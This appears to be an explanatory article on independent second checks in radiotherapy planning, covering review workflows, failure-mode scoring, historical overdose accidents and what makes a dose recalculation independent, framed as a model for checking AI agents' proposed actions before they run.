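# Independent second checks for AI agent actions, modelled on radiotherapy plan verification

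## How a radiotherapy plan is made and checked before treatment

Radiotherapy treats cancer with beams of high-energy radiation, usually from a linear accelerator, a machine that rotates around the patient. A dose strong enough to destroy a tumour can also injure nearby organs, so hospital staff work out each treatment in advance, as a detailed computer file (the plan), and check it before the patient receives any radiation. Several people examine the plan, and at least one program recalculates the dose using a different method. Each of these is a second check, in which someone or something other than the plan's maker examines the finished plan before treatment.

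A similar need arises with AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Before each step, an agent prepares a proposed action, which is the exact command or tool call to be run. Like a radiotherapy plan, a proposed action describes an act completely before it happens. The plan lists the angle, shape and output of every beam, and a command to pay an invoice specifies the account and the sum. A checker can therefore read exactly what the machine or computer is about to do in time to stop it. How much agent developers can borrow from medicine depends on what the medical checks compare and how well they work.

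### From CT scan to first treatment

For a patient with lung cancer, the oncologist in charge of treatment first orders a planning CT scan. Staff call this session simulation, because the patient lies in the same position as during treatment. Radiation therapists, who also run the treatment machine, position the patient, fit any device that keeps the body still, and take the scan. They mark the skin to record the isocentre, the point around which the machine rotates and at which its beams meet. An error in that point shifts the whole treatment. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021), the plan-review guideline of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), cites a report from a US incident-reporting system in which 15% of the events involved a wrong isocentre.

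The oncologist then outlines the visible tumour on the CT images, followed by a larger volume including tissue likely to contain cancer cells too few to see. Adding a further margin for small daily differences in the patient's position gives the planning target volume. The oncologist may let the planner add this margin and outline nearby organs such as the heart, but must review and approve the results.

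The oncologist alone is responsible for the prescription. It specifies the part of the body and the side to treat, the type of radiation, the total dose, and the number of sessions, called fractions, that divide the dose. For example, an oncologist might prescribe 60 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) in 30 fractions of 2 gray.

A planner, usually a dosimetrist (a specialist in treatment planning) or a medical physicist, then builds the plan in the treatment planning system. This software calculates the radiation dose in the patient and the machine settings that will deliver it. The settings include the angle of each beam, the positions of the metal leaves that shape it, and the number of monitor units (MU), the units in which the machine measures out radiation. If nothing else changes, doubling the MU doubles the dose.

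Once the oncologist accepts the plan, the planner sends it to the oncology information system, the database that holds the patient's chart and supplies the settings to the treatment machine. The planning and information systems share one database in some hospitals, but where they come from different vendors, a beam or setting can be lost in the transfer. On each treatment day, the therapists lay the patient in the recorded position, line up the skin marks, take images if the prescription calls for them, and start the beam. A patient prescribed 30 fractions, or treatment sessions, comes every weekday for six weeks.

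### The checks in order

Seven checks fall along this route, usually in the following order.

1. Peer review of outlines and prescription: other oncologists, with physicists and planners, compare the outlines and the intended dose with the patient's scans and with accepted practice for the disease.
2. Physician's plan approval: the oncologist compares the calculated dose in the tumour and organs with the clinical goals.
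3. Physics plan review: a medical physicist compares the whole plan and chart with the prescription, the simulation record and the data in the information system.
4. Recalculation of dose: a second program works out the dose or the MU again, and the physicist compares its answer with the planning system's.
5. Measurement on a phantom: physics staff deliver the plan to a phantom, an object with radiation detectors that stands in for the patient, and compare the measured dose with the calculated one.
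6. Therapists' check: before the first session, the therapists compare the settings and set-up instructions in the information system with the approved plan and prescription.
7. Weekly chart check: a physicist compares the treatment delivered so far with the prescription.

Hospitals vary the order, sometimes for good reason. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes and incident reporting* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) describes two changes at Northwell Health in New York. Peer review there used to happen weekly, after treatments had begun, and it rarely altered a patient's care. In 2012 staff moved it ahead of planning and held it daily. Over time they found that 28% of cases needed some modification before the planner could start. They also added a physics review before the oncologist sees the plan, because physicists had been sending plans back for technical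 faults after the oncologist had approved them, and the oncologist then had to review each corrected plan again.

The University of Utah's clinic follows a more conventional sequence, which Rassiah, Su and colleagues (2020) describe in *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to generate an initial plan*. The dosimetrist makes the plan, the oncologist reviews it, the dosimetrist exports it, and a physicist checks it last. The clinic's information system blocks treatment unless both the oncologist and the physicist have approved the plan, so staff cannot accidentally skip the check.

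Recalculation and the comparison of transferred data are the most mechanical of these steps. *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Maryland does both. A commercial program, Mobius3D, reads the CT images and the plan and computes the dose throughout the body with its own algorithm. A program written in the department compares the machine settings in the information system with those in the planning system, and for most settings it accepts no difference. Two dose algorithms never agree that closely, so recalculation needs an action level, the size of disagreement at which work must stop until someone explains it. The physicist's checklist in Xia and colleagues includes a difference of less than 5%, which is less than 0.1 gray for a fraction of 2 gray.

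Measurement on a phantom also tests the treatment machine. The weekly check comes too late to protect the first session, but it can still protect later ones. Xia and colleagues recommend doing it at least once every five treatment sessions, and using the first weekly check to look again for gross errors that the initial plan review missed. They also advise physicists to take turns, so that one person does not do every weekly check for the same patient. How independent each of these checks is depends on what it shares with the work it examines.

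### How Task Group 275 chose what to check

A plan and its chart contain far more items than a physicist can examine with equal care. The AAPM asked its Task Group 275 to decide which matter most, and Ford, Conroy and colleagues (2020) published the result as *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy*. They used failure mode and effects analysis, a method borrowed from military and industrial engineering.

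A failure mode is a way in which a step can go wrong. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide* takes the step of importing images into the planning system. A member of staff might select the wrong patient's scan, and the patient could then receive a dose in the wrong place. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: how often its cause is likely to occur (O), how severe the effect would be if the failure reached the patient (S), and how hard it would be to detect in time (D). A high D means that the failure is hard to detect. The product is the risk priority number:

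RPN = O × S × D

If a team scores the wrong-scan failure 2 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 4 for difficulty of detection, the failure's risk priority number is 2 × 9 × 4 = 72, on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

Task Group 275 collected its failure modes from its members, their colleagues and incident reports, according to *TG-275 Summary and Q&A*, an article by Radformation, which sells plan-checking software. Ford and colleagues identified 112 high-risk failure modes for the initial review of photon and electron plans, the common forms of external treatment, and another 55 for the weekly and end-of-treatment reviews.

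The group also surveyed AAPM members on what they already checked. In *AAPM task group report 275.S*, Schofield, Conroy and colleagues (2023) analysed the 1,370 replies from the United States and Canada and linked the ten highest-scoring failure modes to 28 distinct checks. Errors in data transfer tended to score low because staff can detect them easily. Schofield and colleagues suggest that physicists who must verify transfers between two vendors' systems may have less time to check the outlines, where several of the highest risks lie.

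The scores are expert judgements, and they depend on the clinic. Rassiah and colleagues gave a scan of the wrong body site only 3 for severity, because at their clinic in Utah the oncologist and dosimetrist attend the scan and would have it repeated. Multiplying the scores can also hide severity, which matters most. In *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 failure modes. Treating with the wrong version of a plan and a collision between parts of the machine both came out at 72, although the first scored 9 for severity and the second scored below 8.

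Rangel and colleagues tried a replacement from the car industry, a look-up table that gives severity the most weight and detection the least. It selected 7 of the 63 failures, while the older rule selected 30. The older rule takes the top quarter of failures by the product of their three scores, plus any with a severity of 8 or more. The wrong plan version is not among the 7, so the new table did not fix the problem in the example. The Ontario physicists also disagreed more about detection than about the other two scales, even after discussion, which is a problem for anyone who uses the scores to design checks.

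Neither method accounts for how many patients a failure would affect. A random, one-off error usually affects one patient, but a systematic error, such as a wrong figure in the data that describe the beam, recurs in every plan that uses that figure. Rangel and colleagues suggest a fourth factor to capture this difference.

### The minimum standard

Task Group 275 aimed to be thorough, so its checks take time. Xu and colleagues counted 151 items in its list for the initial review, compared with 44 in the public draft of guideline 11.a. Eight physicists estimated how long each list would take by hand for a complex plan. The median estimate was 73 minutes for the task group's list and 50 minutes for the draft guideline's, though individual estimates for the shorter list ranged from 9 to 67 minutes.

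Xia and colleagues wrote guideline 11.a to define the minimum that the AAPM would consider prudent in any clinic, including those with few staff. They shortened the physicist's checklist partly by moving some items to separate checklists for the simulation therapists, the planner and the treatment therapists. The lists for the planner, the physicist and the treatment therapists separate recommended items from optional ones. The most critical items, such as the prescription and the isocentre, are deliberately included on both the physicist's and the treatment therapists' lists. The planner also does a self-check, which is useful but does not count as a second check because the planner made the plan.

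The guideline also requires a physicist to complete the initial review before the first treatment session. If the only physicist also made the plan, a certified dosimetrist reviews it, and the physicist recalculates the dose by a method other than the planning system. For an emergency at night in a hospital with no physicist on call, an oncologist may do the review, and a physicist then reviews the plan on the next working day.

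In their guideline, Xia and colleagues expect a physicist to notice an obviously mistaken prescription, but they say that judging its accuracy and completeness is outside the physicist's training and responsibility. This limit matters because a wrong prescription is an input error, a mistake made before the plan exists, and a planner can follow the prescription perfectly.

### Coverage, detection rate and specificity

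Three measures describe how good a check is. Coverage is the share of errors the check could find if someone performed it perfectly. Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of errors reaching the check that it finds. Specificity is the share of correct plans that it passes. The counts below are invented and describe a check on 1,000 plans, 50 of which contain one error each.

| Plans | Alarm | Passed | Total |
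|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Error within the check's reach | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Error outside its reach | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No error | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All plans | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 40 of 50, or 80%. The detection rate is 20 of 50, or 40%, and specificity is 931 of 950, or 98%. Few correct plans trigger an alarm, but almost half of the 39 alarms are false because correct plans are much more common than faulty ones. Of the 961 plans that pass, 30 still contain an error, so the check has lowered the share of faulty plans from 5% to about 3%.

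The detection rate depends on which errors are counted. A study that Riegel and colleagues cite counts only the errors that the check could have found. By that method, the detection rate in the table would be 20 of 40, or 50%.

Coverage is easier to estimate because a committee can do it on paper. Ten physicists at Northwell Health took the 46 failure modes in the task group's report with risk priority numbers above 100 and identified which steps in their own workflow could catch each one. Daily peer review could at least partly catch 24 of them, and the early physics review 14. Five had no adequate check at any step, including miscommunication about earlier radiation, a pacemaker or pregnancy. These counts give common and rare failures equal weight. When Riegel and colleagues sorted two years of local incident reports into the same categories, the most common was failure to assess pregnancy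 status, which is not among the task group's ten highest risks.

Rassiah and colleagues recorded 210 errors caught in about 5,000 physics checks over two years, or roughly four per hundred checks. The detection rate cannot be calculated from these records because they don't include the errors the physicists missed.

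## The overdoses that made the case for a second check

Four overdoses between 2000 and 2006 show how errors get past a hospital's checks. They are a large part of the case for having a second person or program recalculate each patient's dose.

### Panama, 2000–2001

The Instituto Oncológico Nacional in Panama treated patients with a cobalt machine. The machine's radioactive source emits radiation constantly, so the length of the exposure sets the dose, as monitor units do on a linear accelerator. Staff put shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, and a physicist traced the outline of each block into the treatment planning system. The system accepted no more than four blocks per beam when calculating a full map of the dose, but one oncologist wanted maps for treatments that used five.

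The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later sent a team of doctors and physicists, who described what happened next in *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). At first the hospital's physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, knowing that this made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they began tracing all the blocks as if they were one, following the inner edges in one loop and the outer edges in a second. The calculated treatment time was correct if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice as long as it should have been if they ran in the same direction. The software gave no warning, and its diagram of the blocks looked the same either way.

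Because of the error, 28 patients with prostate or cervical cancer received doses roughly 50–100% too high. By the time the IAEA team arrived in May 2001, eight had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation.

Two physicists had signed every chart. The second confirmed that the first had copied the numbers correctly from the computer's printout, but neither checked the treatment time itself. In November 2000 the oncologists noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients and asked for a review. The physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong. Outside auditors visited in February 2001, while the overdoses were continuing, measured the dose from a beam with one block, and found it within about 2% of the prescribed dose. Nobody had told the auditors about the new way of tracing several blocks, which the hospital had never put in writing. The physicists found the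 fault in March.

### Épinal, 2004–2005

At the Jean Monnet hospital in Épinal, in eastern France, the error began with a change of wedges. A wedge makes the dose slope from one side of the beam to the other, which helps to spare organs near the tumour. A static wedge is a piece of metal placed in the beam. With a dynamic wedge, the machine creates the slope by moving part of its shielding during the exposure. Metal absorbs some of the radiation, so a static wedge needs more monitor units (MU) to deliver the same dose.

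In May 2004 the hospital switched from static to dynamic wedges for prostate cancer. Staff also had to change a setting in the planning software, but did not do so for some patients. For those patients, the software kept adding monitor units (MU) to compensate for a metal wedge that was no longer in the beam. Wack and Lalande (2007), in *Résumé du rapport ASN n° 2006 ENSTR 019*, the summary of the official French inquiry, counted 23 overdosed patients between 6 May 2004 and 1 August 2005. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in *L'éthique médicale en question au procès des surirradiés d'Épinal* that Wack, at the later trial, described the cause as an unticked box.

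The inquiry's summary gives no percentage for the overdose. *Epinal radiotherapy accident* (2007), a French journal article, puts it at 20%. Bourguignon (2021), who counts 24 patients, puts it at 20–30%.

The mistake spread through training. Two operators each saw a demonstration of the new method, one correct and one containing the error. Between them they taught five colleagues, who used the method as they had been taught it.

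Before the switch, the hospital had two checks that could have exposed the error. Staff calculated the MU separately and measured the dose on the patient's body during treatment (in vivo dosimetry). Both checks needed adapting to work with dynamic wedges, but the hospital dropped them instead. Symptoms appeared from January 2005, but according to Bourguignon the doctors played them down. That summer an oncologist and the department's only physicist reviewed all the files and found the error. All 23 patients were injured, and at least ten had severe complications.

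### Glasgow, 2006

Lisa Norris was 15 when the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow gave her an overdose of radiation during treatment for a brain tumour. The Scottish Executive's report, *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006), dates the overdose to between 5 and 31 January 2006. A UK government review puts her dose at 58% above the prescribed amount.

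Staff at the centre were used to copying a normalised number of MU (the number for a standard dose) by hand from one program to another, then scaling it up to the prescribed dose. After a software upgrade, according to *Lisa Norris' Death by Software Changes*, the programs transferred the actual number electronically, already scaled, and staff scaled it again. As an invented example, suppose a beam needs 100 MU per gray and the prescription is 1.6 gray per session. The correct setting is 160 MU. Multiplying by 1.6 a second time gives 256 MU, which is 60% too much.

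In this case senior staff checked the plan but missed the "single erroneous entry" on the planning form that the official report blamed for the overdose, according to Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose*. The inspector also identified inexperience, gaps in supervision and ineffective double-checking. The error came to light when the same planner repeated it for another patient and it was caught, according to BBC News. Norris had serious burns from the overdose. She died that October of her tumour, according to a later report by the same inspector, the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016).

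### New York, 2005

The New York patient was having intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), in which the machine's metal leaves move during treatment to vary the dose across each beam. Staff revised the plan partway through the course, and the computer failed while saving the new version. The saved file lacked the instructions for the leaves, so the machine delivered its beams with the leaves wide open. Each session with this file gave several times the intended dose. Staff tested the revised plan on a phantom only after several of these sessions, and then saw that the leaves were not moving.

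In *Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies*, a draft report for the International Commission on Radiological Protection, Ortiz, Cosset and colleagues (2009) advise staff to verify a plan's data routinely, and especially after a computer crash, because ordinary backups may not help. They also warn that measurement on a phantom may be the only major safeguard for some new techniques. Staff in New York had that safeguard but used it too late.

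### Would a second calculation have stopped them?

Ortiz and colleagues conclude that a separate calculation for each patient "would have avoided most of the major accidental exposures". Their premises are that the error was large, that a simple separate calculation would have given a visibly different number, and that someone would then have stopped the treatment.

The first premise is secure. The overdoses ranged from about 20% to several times the intended dose, far above a 5% action level.

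Panama gives the best support for the second. To find out what the patients had received, the IAEA team multiplied a few numbers from each chart. For the front beam of the first patient in its table, the calculation was:

1.51 min × 1.77 Gy/min × 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.982 = 1.64 Gy

The first two numbers are the exposure time and the machine's dose rate. The other three correct for the size of the beam, the depth of the tumour, and the tray that holds the blocks. Adding the doses from the remaining three beams gives 4.71 gray for one day's treatment, while a typical session delivers about 2. Anyone who had done this calculation before the first session would have seen that something was badly wrong.

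It is less clear whether a second check would have prevented the other accidents. Wack and Lalande believed that the separate MU calculation could have caught the error at Épinal if the hospital had kept it, but they also found that it did not work with dynamic wedges. A calculation still set up for metal wedges might have used the same false assumption as the software and produced the same wrong answer. The hospital needed to update the calculation when it switched to dynamic wedges.

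In Glasgow the planning software calculated correctly, and the error arose when staff used its result, so recalculating that result would not have revealed the error. To find it, a checker had to calculate from the prescription and compare the answer with the final number on the treatment form. In New York, a check of the monitor units alone could have missed the fault, because the missing data described the leaves. Ortiz and colleagues doubted in 2009 that a simple calculation was feasible for IMRT. Programs such as Mobius3D can now recalculate the dose throughout the body, but they need to read the file that the machine will use.

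The third premise is the weakest, as an accident at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre in September 2015 shows. According to the Scottish Government report, the prescription was 20 gray in five sessions, with each session split equally between two opposing beams. Each beam therefore had to deliver 2 gray per session, which required a setting of about 246 MU. A radiographer (the British term for a radiation therapist) calculated twice that by hand. A second radiographer repeated the calculation and got the same wrong answer. The department's checking program, RadCalc, then warned that the figure was 100% too high.

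A physicist produced RadCalc figures that agreed with the radiographers' result. The saved calculation shows that they agreed because the dose entered for the beam had changed from 2 gray to 4. The staff who gave the treatment did not notice that the number of monitor units (MU) was unusually high, and the patient received double the intended dose, as STV News' *Cancer patient given double the radiation dose required* reported.

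Ortiz and colleagues had argued that if two people reach nearly the same result, a major undetected error is extremely unlikely, because both would have to make a mistake of the same size in the same direction. Two people in Edinburgh did make the same mistake, and the inspector found that the hospital's written method for the calculation was unclear, which could lead even careful people to the same error. Ortiz and colleagues also said that the two calculations must be truly independent, and by that standard the second radiographer's was not. RadCalc, however, produced a visibly different number, and the treatment went ahead anyway. A warning protects the patient only if someone has to explain the disagreement before treatment, without just changing the check's inputs until the answers match.

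People do sometimes stop when they see a discrepancy. Staff in New York stopped the overdoses after the phantom measurement, and staff in Glasgow caught the error in the second patient's plan. So the third premise holds for some staff some of the time, but we can't tell from accident reports how often.

### Hindsight, testing and missing cases

These checks existed before the overdoses, which weakens the objection that an investigator who already knows the cause can always name a check that would have found it. Épinal had a separate MU calculation until it switched wedges. In Panama, auditors recalculated treatment times by hand for randomly selected charts in 1999 and came within 1% of the computer's results. The hospital's staff could have done the same for every patient.

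A more serious challenge is that a different precaution might have worked better. Epstein (2010), in *Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?*, blames the Glasgow overdose on a failure to test the software upgrade before using it on patients. He points out that planning went wrong in four of the five cases in which staff used the new system for this type of treatment. Staff in Panama and Épinal had also introduced new methods without proper testing. One good test could have protected every later patient, with far less effort than checking each plan.

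But a test covers only the situations the testers think to try. In Panama, the result depended on the direction in which a physicist traced the second loop. A tester who happened to trace it in the safe direction would have approved the method. Recalculating each patient's dose would have exposed the error without anyone having to guess its cause. The IAEA team recommended both formal tests of new procedures and a manual check of every patient's calculated dose before the first treatment.

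The objection that these cases are a biased selection is harder to answer. They are famous because patients were badly hurt, and in most of them the crucial check was missing or late. If a physicist catches a doubled dose before treatment, there is no public inquiry. The accident reports also don't count the correct plans that a check delays. According to *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, from the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine (IPEM), UK hospitals reported 24 incidents between May 2000 and August 2006 that were likely to have caused clinically significant harm, or about 3 per 100,000 courses of treatment. At that rate, a department treating 1,100 patients a year, as Panama's did, would have one such incident about every 30 years. The four accidents show that a second calculation can prevent severe harm, but they cannot show how much harm it prevents in a typical hospital.

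### Large errors and small inaccuracies

The accidents support using a second calculation to catch large errors in individual patients' doses. They give much less reason to use it to refine a dose by a few per cent. Two sound programs can differ by that much because they model the body differently.

*Determination and use of patient curvature correction factors in electron MU calculations* (2025) describes an audit in which 22 of 50 independent checks fell outside a hospital's 5% limit. The planning system simulated the radiation's path through the patient's CT scan, while the checking program used a table of measured machine outputs. On average their answers differed by 5.3%. If one answer were double the other, there would almost certainly be a mistake, but you can't tell from a gap of about 5% whether anyone has made one, or which program is closer to the truth.

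According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a separate fault at Épinal gave 424 patients smaller overdoses, of 8–10%, because staff had not counted the radiation from images taken before treatment. Recalculating those patients' plans would probably not have revealed the problem, since the plans left out the imaging dose. To find it, someone had to add up all the radiation the patients received, whether or not it was planned.

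## What makes a second check independent

Two people can do the same calculation and make the same mistake, as two radiographers did in Edinburgh. To protect the patient, the second calculation has to be independent of the first. Stern, Heaton and colleagues (2011) set out what that requires in *Verification of monitor unit calculations for non-IMRT clinical radiotherapy*, the report of the AAPM's Task Group 114. They were writing about conventional treatment, in which the beam keeps one shape while it is on, and they asked for four things:

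1. The checker uses a different method or program from the one that produced the plan.
2. The checking program has its own data files describing the treatment machine.
3. The checker verifies each patient's inputs, such as the depth of the tumour and the size of the field, at their source.
4. The checker took no part in the original calculation.

Each requirement helps prevent a different kind of mistake in the plan from being repeated in the check. A bug in the planning software is unlikely to be in a program that someone else wrote. A wrong figure in the planning system's data does not affect a program with its own data. If a planner types in the wrong depth, a checker who measures the depth on the CT scan will notice. A planner who has misread the prescription will probably misread it again, but a colleague seeing it for the first time may not.

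Stern and colleagues do not accept a second beam model inside the planning system as a check. A beam model is the set of numbers the software uses to represent one machine's radiation. Even if a physicist built the second model from fresh measurements, the same code would calculate both doses from the same outlines, so a fault in the code would affect both. In Panama the error came from the way the planning system handled the outlines of the blocks, and a calculation with a second beam model would have repeated it.

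In radiotherapy, staff may transfer the plan's settings electronically into the checking program, because typing them by hand takes time and introduces errors that lead to false alarms. But someone must confirm the transferred values against the prescription and the settings that the machine will use. Without that step, the check covers the planning system's arithmetic but not the values that went into it.

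### Random and systematic errors

Repeating a calculation exposes most random errors, such as reading the wrong row of a table, because the same slip would probably not happen twice. It mostly misses systematic errors, which lie in the procedure, program or data table that both calculations use. Some simple algebra shows why:

first answer = correct answer + shared error + first calculation's own error

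second answer = correct answer + shared error + second calculation's own error

first answer − second answer = first calculation's own error − second calculation's own error

An error shared by both calculations cancels out when their answers are compared. If the two answers agree to within 1%, there is probably no large slip in either calculation, but both could still be wrong by the same amount. Repetition can't be relied on to expose a systematic error, though it sometimes does, because the second person may interpret an unclear instruction differently or notice that the answer is odd for that type of treatment.

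Stern and colleagues observe that computers have shifted errors from random towards systematic. A physicist calculating monitor units by hand might misread a table or multiply incorrectly, and a colleague using the same tables would usually catch the mistake. A planning system does not make multiplication errors, but if someone has loaded a wrong figure into its tables, running the program again gives the same wrong answer.

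More recent evidence fits this account. *A pathway away from measurement‐based patient‐specific QA* (Barnes, 2025) describes a risk analysis by O'Daniel and colleagues that ranked limitations of the planning system's algorithm and errors in setting up the system among the highest risks. Such errors affect a whole hospital, not just one patient. IROC-Houston, a US centre that audits radiotherapy, reported that most errors in delivering IMRT involved the planning system's dose calculation, according to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations*.

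People still choose and enter many of the inputs, though, so random errors have not gone away.

### A wedge that is not in the beam

Take an invented example in which an oncologist prescribes 200 centigray (cGy), or 2 gray, from a single beam. Under reference conditions the machine delivers 1.0 cGy per MU. Three factors adjust this output for the patient: 0.98 for the size of the field (the output factor), 0.80 for the depth of the tumour, and 0.70 for a metal wedge that lets through 70% of the radiation. Dividing the prescribed dose by the dose per MU gives the setting:

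MU = 200 ÷ (1.0 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.70) = 364

Now suppose the planner selected the wedge by mistake and the machine will treat without it. Each MU then delivers 1.0 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784 cGy. The patient receives 200 ÷ 0.70, or about 286 cGy, which is 43% too much.

A checker who copies the wedge entry from the plan gets 364 again. Using a different program with its own data makes no difference, since any sound program will add MU to make up for a wedge. A checker who works from the actual field, which has no wedge, gets a different answer:

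MU = 200 ÷ (1.0 × 0.98 × 0.80) = 255

The planned setting is 43% higher than this, far beyond any reasonable action level.

The planner's slip was random. If the planner prepared the same plan again from scratch, they would probably leave the wedge out. But a checker who copies the entry does not repeat that part of the work, so both calculations contain the error and comparing them does not reveal it, just as with an error in a shared table. A second calculation can therefore miss even a random error if the checker starts too late in the process.

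### Why a simpler method can help

The calculation above needs five numbers and a pocket calculator. Physicists have long used such "hand" calculations, based on tables of beam data, to check far more sophisticated planning systems. According to *Comparison of monitor unit calculations performed with a 3D computerized planning system*, a hand calculation should in principle be less accurate because it ignores the curve of the patient's surface and the slant of the beam. But an earlier study it cites found that comparing hand calculations with the planning system's results was useful for identifying systematic errors.

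The check has so few inputs that a physicist can see them all at once and trace each to its source. Its method also has little in common with the planning system's algorithm, so the same fault is unlikely to appear in both. A calculation accurate to 3% is good enough to find a 43% error.

Methods that calculate dose by multiplying a few factors are fast, but *Automatic, machine‐agnostic, convolution‐based beam, and fluence modeling for Monte Carlo independent dose* reports that their accuracy is limited near the edge of a field, in the shallow region where the dose is still building up, and where tissue density varies. In the lung, for example, the check may be off by more than the error a physicist hopes to find.

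### Setting the action level

Stern and colleagues recommend action levels of roughly 2 to 5%, depending on how complex the calculation is. Two sound methods should agree closely for a square field on a flat, uniform body, so a 4% gap there probably means something is wrong. The same gap is less surprising for an irregular field that crosses lung. A single limit would either miss errors in the simple case or raise false alarms in the complex one.

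A hospital can also base its limits on its own records. Jolly, Dunn and Kenny collected 1,000 results from the recalculation program Mobius3D for *A clinical database to assess action levels and tolerances* (2016). For several groups of plans, they set the action level two standard deviations from the average difference and an outer tolerance at three. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 5% of plans fall outside the action level and 0.3% outside the tolerance.

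Limits of this kind describe what is usual, which may not be correct. Suppose a wrong figure in the planning system makes its doses differ from the check by 3% on average. A plan with a 3% difference would then look typical, and a correct plan might trigger the alarm. Before using the average as a baseline, physicists have to find out why it isn't zero.

Hoffmann, Linaa and Møller (2025), in *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient‐specific quality assurance*, used plans for 100 patients at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark to work out which action levels would correspond to different rates of failed checks, and so to different workloads. An accurate checking program is valuable here because the more closely it matches the planning system on correct plans, the tighter the limit a department can set without having to investigate more of them.

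### Testing the checking program

The checking program needs its own commissioning, which means measuring the machine's beam and confirming that the program calculates the dose correctly before anyone relies on it. Otherwise staff cannot tell whether the plan or the check is wrong when they disagree, and may start to assume that the check is always at fault.

Adjusting the checking program until it agrees with the planning system reduces false alarms, but it can copy the planning system's errors into the check. *Generation, validation, and benchmarking of a commercial independent Monte Carlo calculation beam* (Adamson, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) describes a checking program for radiosurgery, which gives high doses to small targets, in patients with several brain tumours. The researchers avoided copying errors in this way by fitting the program's beam model to measurements instead of to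 the planning system's data. They then tested it on a separate set of measurements. The calculation and measurement differed by an average of 1.9% for six targets in a head phantom, and by 5% for the smallest target, which was 4 millimetres across.

Measurements can also reveal errors that a comparison between programs would miss. In *Evaluation of an independent dose calculation software based on AAPM Task Group*, Dias, Avelino and colleagues tested a checking program at a clinic in Brasília, using 71 points for each of two beam energies. At the lower energy, the program's dose was outside the action level at 8 points when compared with measurement, but at only 2 when compared with the planning system. So at six or more points, the program agreed acceptably with the planning system but not with the measured dose. Unless the measurements were wrong, the planning system must have been off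 in the same direction as the program at those points, though perhaps only slightly. Dias and colleagues considered the discrepancies either small or clinically unimportant. Several were close to the surface, where the dose changes steeply.

Work on the checking program continues after it enters use. *Beam model development and clinical experience with RadCalc for treatment plan quality* describes a department that treats patients on an MR-linac, a treatment machine with a built-in MRI scanner. Staff used the fourth version of their checking program's beam model to reassess 4,085 clinical plans. For commissioning, they had allowed a difference of 2% in tests that changed one condition and 5% in tests that changed several.

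### What changed for intensity-modulated treatment

*Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification* (Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, 2021) extended Task Group 114's guidance to IMRT, which uses moving leaves, and to volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT), in which the machine also rotates while the beam is on.

Practice was uneven when Zhu and colleagues surveyed AAPM members in 2012. More than half of users calculated the dose at a single point, and only 6% calculated it throughout a volume. A single point is a weak test of IMRT and VMAT plans, because the dose at the centre of a tumour can be right while the dose to the spinal cord is wrong. About 31% of respondents used no checking program for VMAT. The most common limit for IMRT was 5%, but for VMAT the most common answer was that the department had not specified one.

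The new action levels depend on the location of the comparison point in the patient. *Towards implementation of independent calculation-based dose verification in proton therapy* (Chatchumnan, Vimolnoch and colleagues, 2025) gives the task group's levels for the combined dose from all beams as 3% in uniform material and 5% in material of varying density. Adamson and colleagues add a level of 7% for points in varied tissue where the dose is low or changes steeply. Where the dose changes steeply, moving the comparison point by a millimetre can change the dose by several per cent even if both calculations are sound.

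To compare doses throughout a volume, physicists use the gamma index, which combines the difference in dose with the distance between points. The recommended settings are 3% and 2 millimetres. For each point in one dose map, software searches the nearby points in the other map for the smallest value of:

γ = √[(distance ÷ 2 mm)² + (dose difference ÷ 3%)²]

A point passes if γ is at most 1. If the best match is 1 millimetre away and differs by 2%, γ is √(0.25 + 0.44), or 0.83, so the point passes. Adamson and colleagues describe an action limit of 90% of points passing, and Chatchumnan and colleagues give a range of 88–90%.

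These percentages don't show where the failures are, so a plan can pass with one point in ten outside the limit even if most of those points are in the same organ. The task group set no action levels for the dose to a particular organ or tumour, and none specifically for radiosurgery, so Adamson and colleagues derived their own from ten patients' plans. Their action levels for individual tumours ranged from about 5% to 6%.

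IMRT also removed much of the benefit of a simple method, because a physicist cannot follow the calculation by eye and the checking program has to import a long list of leaf positions. Departments therefore depend on electronic transfer, and Stern and colleagues' condition for using it matters more than for a field with one wedge. In practice, other software has to compare the transferred settings with those on the treatment machine, as the University of Maryland's program does.

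### Repetition, redundancy, diversity and separation of duties

Several other safeguards resemble independence and often occur alongside it. Repetition means doing the same work again, which is useful against random slips.

A linear accelerator has two redundant detectors that count monitor units, so if one breaks, the other can stop the beam. But if a physicist calibrates both against the same faulty measurement, both will count wrongly.

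Diversity means using different designs for the same job, such as dose algorithms from two companies. This meets the requirement for a different method, but in the wedge example, even two very different algorithms would both give 364 MU if staff entered the wedge in each.

Separation of duties means that nobody can both prepare and approve a plan. This makes it harder for one person to skip a step or act dishonestly, and it brings in someone who may see the plan differently. At the hospital in Panama, a second physicist signed every chart but only compared the numbers with the printout.

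A hospital can combine all four and still lack an independent check against a given error, because a check is independent only of the errors it would not repeat. A program with its own code and data does not inherit a fault in the planning system's wedge table, but if it imports a wedge entry that is wrong, it will repeat the error.

### Hard cases

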